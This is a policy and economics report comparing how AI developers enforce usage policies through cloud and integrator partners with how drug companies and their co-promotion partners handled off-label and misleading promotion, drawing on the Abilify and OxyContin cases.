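# Enforcing AI usage policies through distribution partners: lessons from pharmaceutical co-promotion

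## What are usage policies, drug labels and distribution partners?

An AI usage policy is a developer's rules for what people may and may not do with its AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each publish one. Many of the people who must follow these rules never deal with the developer. They reach the model through a distribution partner, a company that sells, hosts or builds on another company's model. Partners generally earn more when their customers use the model more, even in ways the developer prohibits.

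Drug companies have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. A regulator decides which uses a company may market a drug for, and the company often shares the marketing with another firm whose income rises with sales. This report compares the two industries because American prosecutors, courts and researchers have documented many cases in which salespeople promoted drugs for unapproved uses.

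### Usage policies

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Many of these developers call theirs an acceptable use policy. Twenty-six explicitly prohibited misinformation, and the same number prohibited harassment. Only seven explicitly mentioned weapons, and only seven mentioned surveillance. A developer makes its policy legally binding by writing it into its terms of service or, for a downloadable model, into the copyright licence.

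A usage policy is legally binding, unlike a model card, the technical sheet that accompanies a new model. A model card may list unsuitable uses, but ignoring it doesn't breach a contract. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch others. Those measures act on the model's output, whereas a usage policy applies to the person, who can break it with output that no filter would stop. For example, a request to sort a list of names and addresses looks harmless but may serve a surveillance programme that the developer prohibits.

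The current policies are detailed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to develop or operate software for weapons targeting, or to track people without their consent, which covers predictive policing and facial recognition. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit real-money gambling and political campaigning, and allow national security work only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that harm a person's rights in areas such as employment or housing if no human supervises them.

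The policy allows some uses only under certain conditions. For example, a clinic may use Claude to recommend a change in a patient's dose, but Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the clinic must tell the patient that AI produced it.

All three developers also reserve the right to make exceptions, so their published policies are best read as defaults. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Google allows exceptions for uses whose public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In an earlier version of the same study, Klyman pointed out that when such deals are private, the developer and its customer know which rules apply, but regulators and the public may assume that the published policy does.

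A developer that suspects a violation can cut the user off. Anthropic lists steps ranging from a warning, through slower service, to termination. It is harder to establish how often developers take these steps. Klyman cites a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, in which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

### Routes from developer to user

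In the simplest route, there is no partner and the user opens an account with the developer. The developer runs the model on machines it controls, receives the prompts (the text and files users submit) and collects the fee.

Cloud platforms are the largest alternative for business customers. They rent out computing over the internet and offer a catalogue of models from several developers alongside their other services. Claude is available on the three biggest: Amazon Web Services (AWS), through its Amazon Bedrock catalogue; Google Cloud; and Microsoft Azure, through Microsoft Foundry. The division of work differs on each.

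AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms, which incorporate its Usage Policy. However, AWS operates the model and processes the prompts and answers, which it does not share with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's policies and the model developers' policies, and AWS can suspend a customer who fails to comply. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to detect breaches of its Usage Policy.

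AWS customers can also buy the version of Claude described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. They log in with an AWS account and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. Google Cloud also offers both a version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. Google Cloud applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude models on its platform and uses its own abuse monitoring to check that customers comply.

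The developer keeps more roles under Microsoft's arrangement. Microsoft puts the charges on the customer's Azure bill, but Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Azure hardware, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Anthropic is also the seller. Automatic safeguards can pass suspicious content to Anthropic's safety staff, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic may therefore see much more of one customer's use than another's, even if their cloud bills are similar.

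Integrators build a model into a larger system for a particular client. The most important example here is Palantir, an American company that supplies data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and large businesses. The client signs a contract with Palantir and may have no agreement with the model's developer. Klyman found that custom contracts between developers and their distributors often contain use restrictions, but could not determine how much these restrictions differ from the developers' published policies.

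Application builders do something similar for a wider public. A company pays for access to a model and builds the model into its own product, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's commercial terms allow this and make the builder responsible for all activity under its account. But only authorised resellers may sell plain access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic prohibits services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions.

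OpenAI used to vet applications individually. In October 2022 it stopped making builders wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Its new policy brings back prior approval, but only for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A company that only builds a model into its own product does not need approval.

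Developers have least control over models that people can download. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied did so with their main models. A cloud platform can host such a model without involving the developer in daily operations. AWS, for example, sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock itself and refers customers to the licences on the models' download pages. A licence can restrict how a model is used, and Falcon 180B's developer used its licence to stop others from offering the model as an online service. But when Klyman wrote, the restrictions in one common family of these licences had not been tested in court, and few people were paid to enforce them.

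| Route | Who signs the contract with the user | Who runs the model | Who can see the prompts | Who collects the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic for the model, AWS for the cloud service | AWS | AWS | AWS bills the customer; Anthropic is the seller |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Anthropic for the model, Google for the cloud service | Google | Google, which monitors for abuse | Google bills the customer |
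| Anthropic-managed Claude through AWS or Google Cloud | Anthropic for the model, the platform for the cloud account | Anthropic | Anthropic | The platform's marketplace bills the customer |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the cloud service | Anthropic, on Azure's hardware or its own | Anthropic | Microsoft bills the customer; Anthropic is the seller |
| Integrator, such as Palantir | Integrator | Integrator, cloud platform or developer, depending on the deal | Integrator; others if the deal allows | Integrator, which pays its supplier |
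| Application builder or reseller | Builder or reseller; the developer's policy still applies | Usually the developer or a cloud platform | Usually the builder and whoever runs the model | Builder or reseller, which pays its supplier |
| Host of a downloadable model, such as Qwen on Bedrock | Host, under the developer's licence | Host | Host | Host |

The column on prompts shows which company handles them. The model and the customer's settings determine whether that company stores the prompts or lets its staff read them.

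### Drug labels and off-label promotion

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for particular uses, based on evidence from clinical trials. The FDA also approves the drug's label, which states its uses, doses and warnings. Most of this text is in the prescribing information for doctors rather than on the bottle. A label can be narrow, covering adults but not children, for example, or epilepsy but not pain.

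Doctors may still prescribe the drug outside its label, because the FDA regulates medical products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. Off-label prescribing is common in cancer treatment and in fields with few trials, such as pediatrics. The evidence supporting it ranges from good to minimal.

The company has no such freedom, because US law generally prohibits off-label promotion, which means marketing a drug for a use, patient group or dose that its label does not cover. Without this rule, a company could win approval for one use that was easy to prove and then market the drug for many others without testing them. Prosecutors have treated drugs promoted off-label as "misbranded", arguing that their labels lack adequate directions for the use the company intends. When public health programmes pay for the prescriptions, the False Claims Act can also apply. It lets the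 government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, sue over false claims for public money.

The prohibition has limits. A company may answer a doctor's unprompted question about an off-label use, and in 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction on free-speech grounds.

A drug label limits the uses a seller can promote, but doctors can still prescribe the drug for other uses and patients can take it for them. A usage policy also binds the user, so a police force that uses Claude for predictive policing breaks the policy unless it has negotiated an exception. A drug company needs the FDA's consent to add a use to the label, whereas an AI developer writes its own policy and can waive it for a customer it trusts. The closest AI equivalent to off-label promotion is a partner selling a model for a use the developer's policy prohibits.

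### Co-promotion

In co-promotion, two companies' sales forces promote the same drug under one brand name. According to Bexis, a writer on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, one company typically has a drug but too few salespeople, and the other has a larger or better-placed sales force and no competing drug. The originator is the company that developed the drug or holds the rights to it.

Originators look for partners because drug marketing has long depended on visits to doctors' offices, and a sales force large enough to make them is expensive to build. Pharmaceutical Executive noted that new drugs often come from companies that cannot market them effectively. It said large firms began to compete for promising compounds because of the success of the painkiller Celebrex and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Pfizer promoted both drugs alongside the companies that brought them to the partnership.

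Drug companies also seek partners for their contacts with doctors. A small company may know the few hundred specialists who treat a disease but have no way to reach the family doctors who write most of the prescriptions. According to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, specialty drug companies usually want a partner so that doctors hear more about their product relative to its rivals, and to reach primary care doctors as well as specialists. If the originator lacks contacts in a specialty, a partner with established relationships there can supply them.

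The terms vary widely. Three lawyers at Ropes & Gray, writing in Bloomberg Law, examined 35 agreements from 2015 to late 2019 that gave a biotechnology company a share in selling its drug alongside a larger partner. Traditionally, the companies split profits and losses equally, but the lawyers had also seen 80–20 splits in the larger company's favour and deals that paid the biotechnology company a set sum for each sales visit. Most of the agreements gave the larger company the final say when the two disagreed. The sample is small and leans towards early-stage drugs, but it suggests that the originator may not be in charge. A small firm with a valuable drug may depend on its partner for most of its sales and lack the power to overrule it.

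A sales force that shares in a drug's profits earns money from off-label prescriptions as well as approved ones. A cloud platform or integrator that charges by usage is in much the same position when a customer uses a model for a prohibited purpose. Can the party that sets the limits make a partner keep to them when the partner also earns money from sales that break them?

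## Why would a partner push a product past its permitted uses?

A partner has a financial reason to promote prohibited uses when the extra income is larger than the losses it expects. If a drug company pays its promotion partner a share *c* of sales, and off-label promotion brings in extra sales of *S*, the partner earns an extra *c* × *S*.

The partner also risks a penalty *F*, such as a fine or a settlement. It faces the penalty only if someone detects the promotion, which has a probability of *p*, and it may have to pay only a share *s* of the bill. It could also lose other business and some of its reputation, an expected loss of *L*. Pushing the drug off-label pays if:

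c × S > p × s × F + L

An indemnity, one company's promise to pay another's legal costs or losses, can reduce s to zero. Abbott Laboratories had both a commission and an indemnity when it co-promoted the painkiller OxyContin with the originator, Purdue Pharma.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A partner earns a 30% commission, and off-label promotion would add $100 million to sales. The chance of detection is 25% and the penalty is $200 million. Detection would also cost the partner $40 million of other business, so L is 25% of that, or $10 million.

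| Invented figures, in $ million | Partner indemnified (s = 0) | Partner pays half the penalty (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's commission | 30 | 30 |
| Partner's expected share of the penalty | 0 | −25 |
| Partner's expected loss of other business | −10 | −10 |
| **Partner's expected result** | **+20** | **−5** |
| Originator's income after commission | 70 | 70 |
| Originator's expected share of the penalty | −50 | −25 |
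| **Originator's expected result** | **+20** | **+45** |
| **Both companies together** | **+40** | **+40** |

With the indemnity, the partner expects to make $20 million by pushing the drug off-label. If it has to pay half the penalty, it expects to lose $5 million and has a reason to stop. It would break even if it paid 40% of the penalty.

The indemnity also makes detection much less of a threat. An indemnified partner risks only its $40 million of other business, so the extra sales are worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeds 75%. For a partner that pays half the penalty, they stop being worthwhile above about 21%.

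Contracts, monitoring and regulation change different terms of the inequality. A contract sets c and s, and can also increase L, for example by letting the originator end the partnership or reclaim past commission. Monitoring mainly increases p, and L grows with it because most of the lost business follows from detection. Monitoring software that can block a prohibited use also reduces S. Regulation sets F, but a government can also increase p by rewarding whistleblowers, or increase s by holding the partner liable regardless of its contract.

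The originator profits from the same sales, so it may not want to enforce the limits. In the example, it expects to come out $20 million ahead even when it pays the whole penalty. When the partner pays half, the originator's expected gain rises to $45 million, so the clause that deters the partner gives the originator more reason to tolerate off-label promotion. The two companies' combined gain is $40 million in both cases, because s only determines how they split the penalty. They could undo the deterrent by agreeing on a 40% commission, after which the partner would again expect a profit, of $5 million. Making off-label promotion unprofitable for the pair requires a higher chance of detection, a larger penalty or more business at risk.

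The table leaves out production costs and the originator's own lost business. An originator with a valuable reputation and several other drugs to sell might well want to stop a partner that was putting them at risk.

The inequality also treats the partner as a single decision-maker, although people within a company have different incentives. A sales representative may collect a bonus this quarter for prescriptions that lead to a settlement the company pays years later. For that representative, s is close to zero even if the company has no indemnity. Of 37 whistleblower complaints that described drug companies' internal practices, 15 mentioned employee incentives.

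### Sales are easier to measure than compliance

A company could try to solve this problem by paying for compliance as well as sales. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why that is difficult. It studies an employer that wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them much better than others. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may produce more items of lower quality, or wear out a shared machine.

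In their model, the worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of the results. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The value of the job to the worker, in money, is:

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × variance of pay

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk. The last part matters because a poor measure contains a lot of luck, and the employer has to compensate a cautious worker for pay that depends on luck. Strong rewards for something hard to measure are therefore expensive.

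Holmstrom and Milgrom then assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort across all tasks, so raising the pay for one task draws effort away from the others. A representative who earns a commission on sales, and nothing for checking that a doctor treats the right patients, has no financial reason to spend time on the checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

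Drug promotion fits this description well. A company can count prescriptions, but compliance depends largely on what a representative tells a doctor in private. In the basic model, the worker merely neglects the unmeasured task. Off-label promotion is worse in one respect, because it increases measured sales, so a commission directly rewards the violation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case in a footnote. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

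Their results suggest several remedies besides a lower commission. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of paying them to do the right thing. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that the people who check compliance don't depend on sales for their income. Or it can replace outside sellers with its own sales force. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics companies tended to do this when some aspects of a representative's performance were hard to measure. A small drug company that sought a partner because it couldn't afford a sales force would struggle to do the same.

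### How AI distribution partners are paid

Cloud platforms' marketplaces generated 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts total revenue for those six months at $16.286 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through these marketplaces.

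The platforms keep part of each sale. The best figures are for 2025 and come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn relaying a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus. Customers bought about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services through Amazon and Google that year. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales. At the same rate, the platforms' share for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.25 billion.

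These payments are recent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, citing the technology publication The Information, put the cloud providers' cut at only about $1.3 million in 2024. Anthropic's cloud sales grew quickly in 2025, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. If the two figures count the same payments, the providers' percentage must have risen steeply as well.

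A commission of 16% understates what a cloud can earn from extra use of Claude, because the cloud also sells the computing that runs it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, EconoTimes reported. It has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Google Cloud grew by 63% in the first quarter of 2026, and The Decoder, again citing The Information, attributed this largely to Anthropic's models running there.

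A minimum commitment can weaken the incentive, because until Anthropic has used up the computing it promised to buy, the cloud receives the same money whether or not a particular customer breaks the rules. But Anthropic's needs have outgrown its long-term contracts. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices, so additional use brought some supplier more income.

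Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion in the company by the end of June 2026, and in one quarter of that year it booked more income from this investment than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. Extra sales of Claude can increase the value of these stakes, which adds to the gain from tolerating prohibited use, but a scandal could reduce it, which adds to L. For a single customer, the effect of a scandal may well be larger, since one account hardly affects Anthropic's value but a well-publicised misuse might.

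Microsoft has had a very different arrangement with OpenAI. When a customer spent a dollar on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counted only its own cut of about 20 cents as revenue, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, June 2026). Microsoft kept the other 80 cents or so and had to cover the cost of running the model from that. The partner's share in the inequality was therefore far higher than for Claude on Amazon or Google, at least before costs.

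The accounting also makes it hard to compare how much the two developers depend on partners. Suppose customers spend $50 with each developer directly and another $50 through a cloud. Anthropic books the full $100 and treats the cloud's cut as a sales cost, so half its revenue comes through a partner. OpenAI books only its $10 share of the cloud sales, which is 17% of its $60 revenue. A large amount of OpenAI use could therefore pass through Microsoft even if the partner percentage in its accounts is low.

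Application builders and resellers generally earn a margin instead of a commission. They pay for the model and charge their own customers a price they choose, so c is what remains after their costs. A builder that charges a flat monthly fee can lose money on a heavy user. Such a builder gains from prohibited uses mainly when those uses attract new subscribers.

Some builders are large enough to matter to the developer. 程 (2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $1.1 billion together. Investors had guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer rival models, but nobody has confirmed it. This concentration has since declined. McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that no customer had provided more than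 10% of revenue so far in 2026, and that the five largest together provided about a quarter.

### How a cloud's motive differs from a sales representative's

Unlike a drug representative, who promotes one product for particular patients, a cloud platform rarely promotes a particular use, so the customer usually decides what to do with the model. The platform is therefore more likely to fail the developer by not looking for violations, or by ignoring one it has found, than by promoting a prohibited use. In this case, S in the inequality is the sales the platform would lose by enforcing the policy. Ignoring violations also saves the cost of investigating them, which the inequality leaves out.

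An integrator is closer to the drug representative. It probably knows what its client wants the model for, and it may lose the whole contract if the developer's policy prohibits that use.

Clouds also host rival models, which affects both sides of the inequality. A hypothetical customer might spend $10 million a year on Claude through a cloud, for a kind of surveillance that Anthropic prohibits. At 16%, the cloud earns $1.6 million from the account, plus whatever it makes from hosting. If it suspends access to Claude and the customer switches to another model on the same platform, the cloud may lose very little, although the surveillance continues. But a cloud with many models also has less to fear from losing one of them, so a developer's threat to withdraw deters it less than it would deter a partner that sold nothing else.

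Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a company shouldn't let salespeople sell competitors' products on commission if it can't measure the salespeople's performance well. A drug company can look for a partner with no competing drug, but an AI developer that wants to reach the big cloud providers' customers has to accept that its models will be sold alongside its rivals'.

Penalties may differ even more, because breaking a usage policy doesn't necessarily break any law. If no fine applies, F is zero regardless of who would have paid it. The cloud provider then weighs only L against its extra income, and much of L depends on what the developer is willing to do.

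The developer may not be willing to do much. At 2025 rates, Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar that a customer spends through Amazon or Google. Much of that goes on computing, which took 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic still has a direct interest in the sale. It also relies on the clouds to collect its money. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were handling 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it, according to 龙. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest, and that the clouds can see its prices and terms, which may influence how hard they promote Claude and how much computing they allocate to it. Anthropic would risk a great deal by leaving a major cloud over one customer's violation. Asking the cloud to suspend that customer is far more realistic.

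As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. The filing also describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", which limits the influence those partners gain by investing.

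This structure makes strict enforcement easier to defend to shareholders, but it doesn't determine how much revenue Anthropic should give up for any particular rule. A developer that wants the revenue can also grant the customer an exception, which leaves the partner with no violation to report.

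## What happened when drug companies shared promotion?

Three American cases don't fit the pattern suggested by the incentives described so far, in which the partner pushes a drug past its label to earn more commission and the originator tries to hold it back to protect its own reputation. Prosecutors accused both the developer of the antipsychotic Abilify and its partner. Purdue pleaded guilty over OxyContin in a case that didn't include its partner, Abbott. The two companies that promoted the cancer drug Tarceva paid a joint settlement.

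### Abilify

The Japanese company Otsuka developed Abilify and agreed to co-promote it in the United States with Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS), an American drug company. The FDA approved the drug in 2002 for schizophrenia, and later for bipolar disorder in adults. The agency had not approved it for children, or for psychosis in elderly people with dementia.

The government alleged that BMS promoted the drug for both groups from 2002 through 2005. According to the Department of Justice's *Bristol-Myers Squibb to Pay More Than $515 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2007), BMS sent its representatives to child psychiatrists and other pediatric specialists. It also created a separate sales force that called almost exclusively on nursing homes, where psychosis caused by dementia is far more common than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

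The Department of Justice's *Otsuka to Pay More than $4 Million to Resolve off-label Marketing Allegations* (2008) describes Otsuka's part. Otsuka's representatives worked in teams led mainly by BMS managers, and some joined the nursing-home sales force. The government also alleged that Otsuka "participated in directing" its own representatives to pediatric specialists. On this account, BMS designed the campaign and Otsuka went along with it. The evidence is thin, though, because it is a few sentences in two press releases by prosecutors.

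A company knows which doctors it sends its representatives to see, so much of the alleged misconduct would have been visible without listening to sales calls. Few nursing home patients have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so a sales force that visits only nursing homes has few patients for whom it can properly promote an antipsychotic approved for those conditions. Otsuka had people on those teams and could have found out where they were going without an audit.

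By March 2008 the FDA had approved Abilify for one of the off-label groups, children, but only for schizophrenia from age 13 and some episodes of bipolar disorder from age 10. For the other group, elderly patients with dementia-related psychosis, it instead required a "black box" warning, its most prominent kind, that antipsychotics increase their risk of death. The FDA announced that warning in April 2005, so by the government's account BMS kept promoting the drug for these patients for months afterwards.

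Three settlements followed:

| Settlement | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| BMS with federal and state authorities, 2007 | Over $515 million | Abilify, payments to doctors and pharmacies, inflated prices for other drugs, and false price reports for an antidepressant |
| Otsuka with federal and state authorities, 2008 | $4 million | Abilify only |
| BMS with 42 states and the District of Columbia, 2016 | $19.5 million | Abilify only, under state consumer-protection laws |

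BMS paid $515 million, almost 130 times as much as Otsuka, but that sum also settled claims that had nothing to do with Abilify, so the two payments can't be compared directly. The BMS settlement resolved all or part of seven whistleblower lawsuits. Some of the allegations concerned Apothecon, a BMS subsidiary that sold generic drugs, and went back to 1994. The total also included $16 million in interest, according to Psychiatric News' *BMS to Pay Huge Fine for Marketing Practices* (2007).

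The only sum that the Department of Justice tied specifically to Abilify was just over $25 million, which BMS paid to give up profits from the illegal promotion. That is about six times Otsuka's $4 million payment. BMS's total for Abilify may be higher, because the rest of the settlement, which the announcement does not break down by drug, may include money for Abilify prescriptions that public health programmes paid for. The two payments may also not be comparable, since Otsuka's settled claims over public money rather than profits.

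Neither announcement gives the companies' split of Abilify's profits or mentions an indemnity, so we cannot work out what share of the penalty each company bore (the *s* in the inequality) or whether it matched that company's share of the profits.

The 2016 settlement rested on different law and partly on different conduct. New York's attorney general accused BMS of playing down side effects such as weight gain and of misrepresenting scientific studies, according to Courthouse News' *Abilify Drugmaker Reaches $19.5M Settlement With States*. Jurisdictions received about $450,000 on average, and New York received $788,774. BMS also agreed not to give free samples to doctors whose practices don't match the drug's label. That term is much easier to check than a general ban on off-label promotion, because a company can compare its sample deliveries with a list of doctors' specialties.

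BMS admitted no wrongdoing in 2007, and said that it faced no criminal charges. Both companies signed corporate integrity agreements.

### OxyContin

The FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995, and Abbott helped Purdue promote it from 1996 through 2002. Much of what is known about their arrangement comes from documents in a lawsuit that West Virginia brought against both companies. A judge unsealed the documents in 2016 at the request of the health news site STAT.

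Abbott was much larger than Purdue and already had relationships with surgeons, anaesthetists, emergency doctors and hospital pain teams. It assigned at least 300 representatives to OxyContin, about as many as Purdue did at first, according to a STAT article quoted in Kentucky Health News' *OxyContin sales reps used food, gifts to convince doctors to buy drugs*. In return, Abbott received the indemnity and up to 30% of net sales, according to Mother Jones' *Pharma Reps Pitched Doctors on Addictive Painkillers*, which also drew on STAT.

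Abbott's earnings from the partnership are less certain. Mother Jones put Abbott's commissions at $374 million by 2002, but the same paragraph gives Purdue's legal fees as "$400", an obvious slip, so the commission figure needs confirmation from another source. STAT, citing court records, reported that Purdue paid Abbott nearly half a billion dollars over the life of the partnership. Both figures could be right if the lower one covers a shorter period, but the higher one is better sourced.

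Abbott's average share was well below 30%. Purdue took in about $2.8 billion from OxyContin between January 1996 and June 2001, and STAT put 2002 sales at $1.6 billion. That makes $4.4 billion even without the second half of 2001. Thirty per cent of that would be $1.3 billion, whereas Abbott's half a billion is about 11%. The top rate presumably applied only to some sales, perhaps those above a target or those to doctors whom Abbott covered.

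A partner deciding whether to promote a drug harder considers what it will earn on the next prescription, not its average earnings. If Abbott earned 30% on additional sales, its incentive was much stronger than the 11% average suggests. The average is more informative about Purdue, which kept almost 90 cents of each dollar before its own costs and so had more to gain from the drug's growth than Abbott did.

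Abbott passed the incentive on to its staff. *How Abbott and Its Sales Reps Quietly Played a Role* (Keown, 2016) reports that representatives could win luxury holidays and bonuses of up to $20,000. In internal memos, Abbott called the campaign a "crusade" and the sales director the "King of Pain". In one memo, it told representatives to highlight that OxyContin had less potential for abuse and addiction than other painkillers.

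Abbott stayed within Purdue's instructions when it did this. The two sales forces shared marketing materials and met regularly to plan, according to the STAT extract in KFF Health News' *Unsealed Documents Reveal Zealous OxyContin Marketing 'Crusade'* (2016). Purdue's representatives made much the same claim.

### What Purdue admitted

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Its president, its chief legal officer and its former chief medical officer pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The company and the three men agreed to pay a total of $634,515,475 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Virginia, *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty*, 2007).

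The crime was in what representatives told doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. US law treats a drug as misbranded if its labelling is misleading, and "labelling" includes the brochures, letters and article reprints that a company uses to sell it. The case was not about off-label promotion. OxyContin's label covered moderate to severe pain in any patient who needed an opioid for more than a few days, so representatives could recommend it for a very large number of patients without going off-label.

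The *Agreed Statement of Facts* that Purdue signed in the case, in federal court for the Western District of Virginia, shows how the claims developed. Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers. An FDA reviewer wrote in 1995 that he would not allow a claim that OxyContin was "better", and another review advised taking care to limit competitive promotion. But in focus groups Purdue had commissioned earlier that year, some doctors said the potential for abuse was the drug's biggest drawback.

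One sentence on the label stated that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug. Supervisors told representatives to use this sentence, and some exaggerated it. They told doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz", that it was less addictive than faster-acting opioids, and even that doctors could use it to identify addicts among their patients.

Purdue also revived a claim after telling the FDA it had dropped it. Its draft launch materials stated that OxyContin produced fewer peaks and valleys in the blood than immediate-release oxycodone. The FDA suggested showing both drugs on the same graph so that readers could judge. In January 1996, Purdue replied that it had deleted the statement. Nearly three years later, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught the claim to all of its district sales managers, using a graph that didn't come from the trial data.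 Starting in 1999, some new representatives drew their own misleading graphs during training at headquarters.

The most deliberate episode concerned withdrawal symptoms. In 2000 a medical journal published an article that Purdue employees had helped write about a study of OxyContin in osteoarthritis patients. The article suggested that patients on low doses could stop abruptly without withdrawal. Purdue sent it to its whole sales force with a note on how to use it. In February 2001 a review of the data identified eleven patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the finding or hold it back because it might add to the bad press. The supervisor decided against writing it up. In the four and a half months after the review, Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

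The conduct Purdue admitted began on about 12 December 1995, the day the FDA approved OxyContin, and continued until 30 June 2001. Abbott promoted the drug for most of that time, but the agreed statement never mentions Abbott. The statement is therefore strong evidence against Purdue but provides none about Abbott, whose conduct is known mainly through STAT's reporting on the West Virginia documents.

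Two days before its guilty plea, Purdue agreed to pay $19.5 million to 26 states and the District of Columbia to settle separate claims that it had promoted OxyContin for off-label uses, according to the press summary in KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*. By coincidence, BMS paid the same amount over Abilify in 2016.

### When Purdue enforced the label

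Purdue insisted on the label when that helped it commercially. The FDA had approved OxyContin for use every twelve hours, but some doctors prescribed it every eight. In 1996 a regional manager wrote that representatives should visit those doctors and persuade them to return to twelve-hour dosing, according to internal documents in the Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin Files*. Purdue's lawyers later told the FDA that it would keep promoting OxyContin as a twelve-hour drug, and listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons. The drug's main selling point was that patients needed fewer doses, and prescribing a third daily dose undermined it.

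Purdue also disciplined sales representatives for improper promotion and reported doctors it suspected of improper prescribing, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. After the plea, Purdue said its executives had tried to prevent misstatements and had corrected those they learned of, which is hard to reconcile with the training it had admitted to. Punishing individual representatives can't achieve much if the company is teaching their managers the false claim.

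None of this amounts to an originator enforcing limits on a partner. GAO described Purdue disciplining representatives, not Abbott as a company. The government's announcements of the Abilify and Tarceva settlements don't mention any attempt by one company to discipline, report or drop the other. Prosecutors had little reason to include such an attempt in a press release, so the omission is only weak evidence that none was made. But an originator that had tried to stop its partner would have had a strong reason to publicise it in its own defence.

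### What the indemnity was worth

West Virginia settled its case in 2004, when Purdue agreed to pay the state $10 million. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. When STAT asked Abbott about the lawsuit twelve years later, it said only that Purdue had indemnified it. In the inequality, Abbott's share of this penalty was zero. Its reputation also suffered little, because its sales methods stayed under seal for more than a decade.

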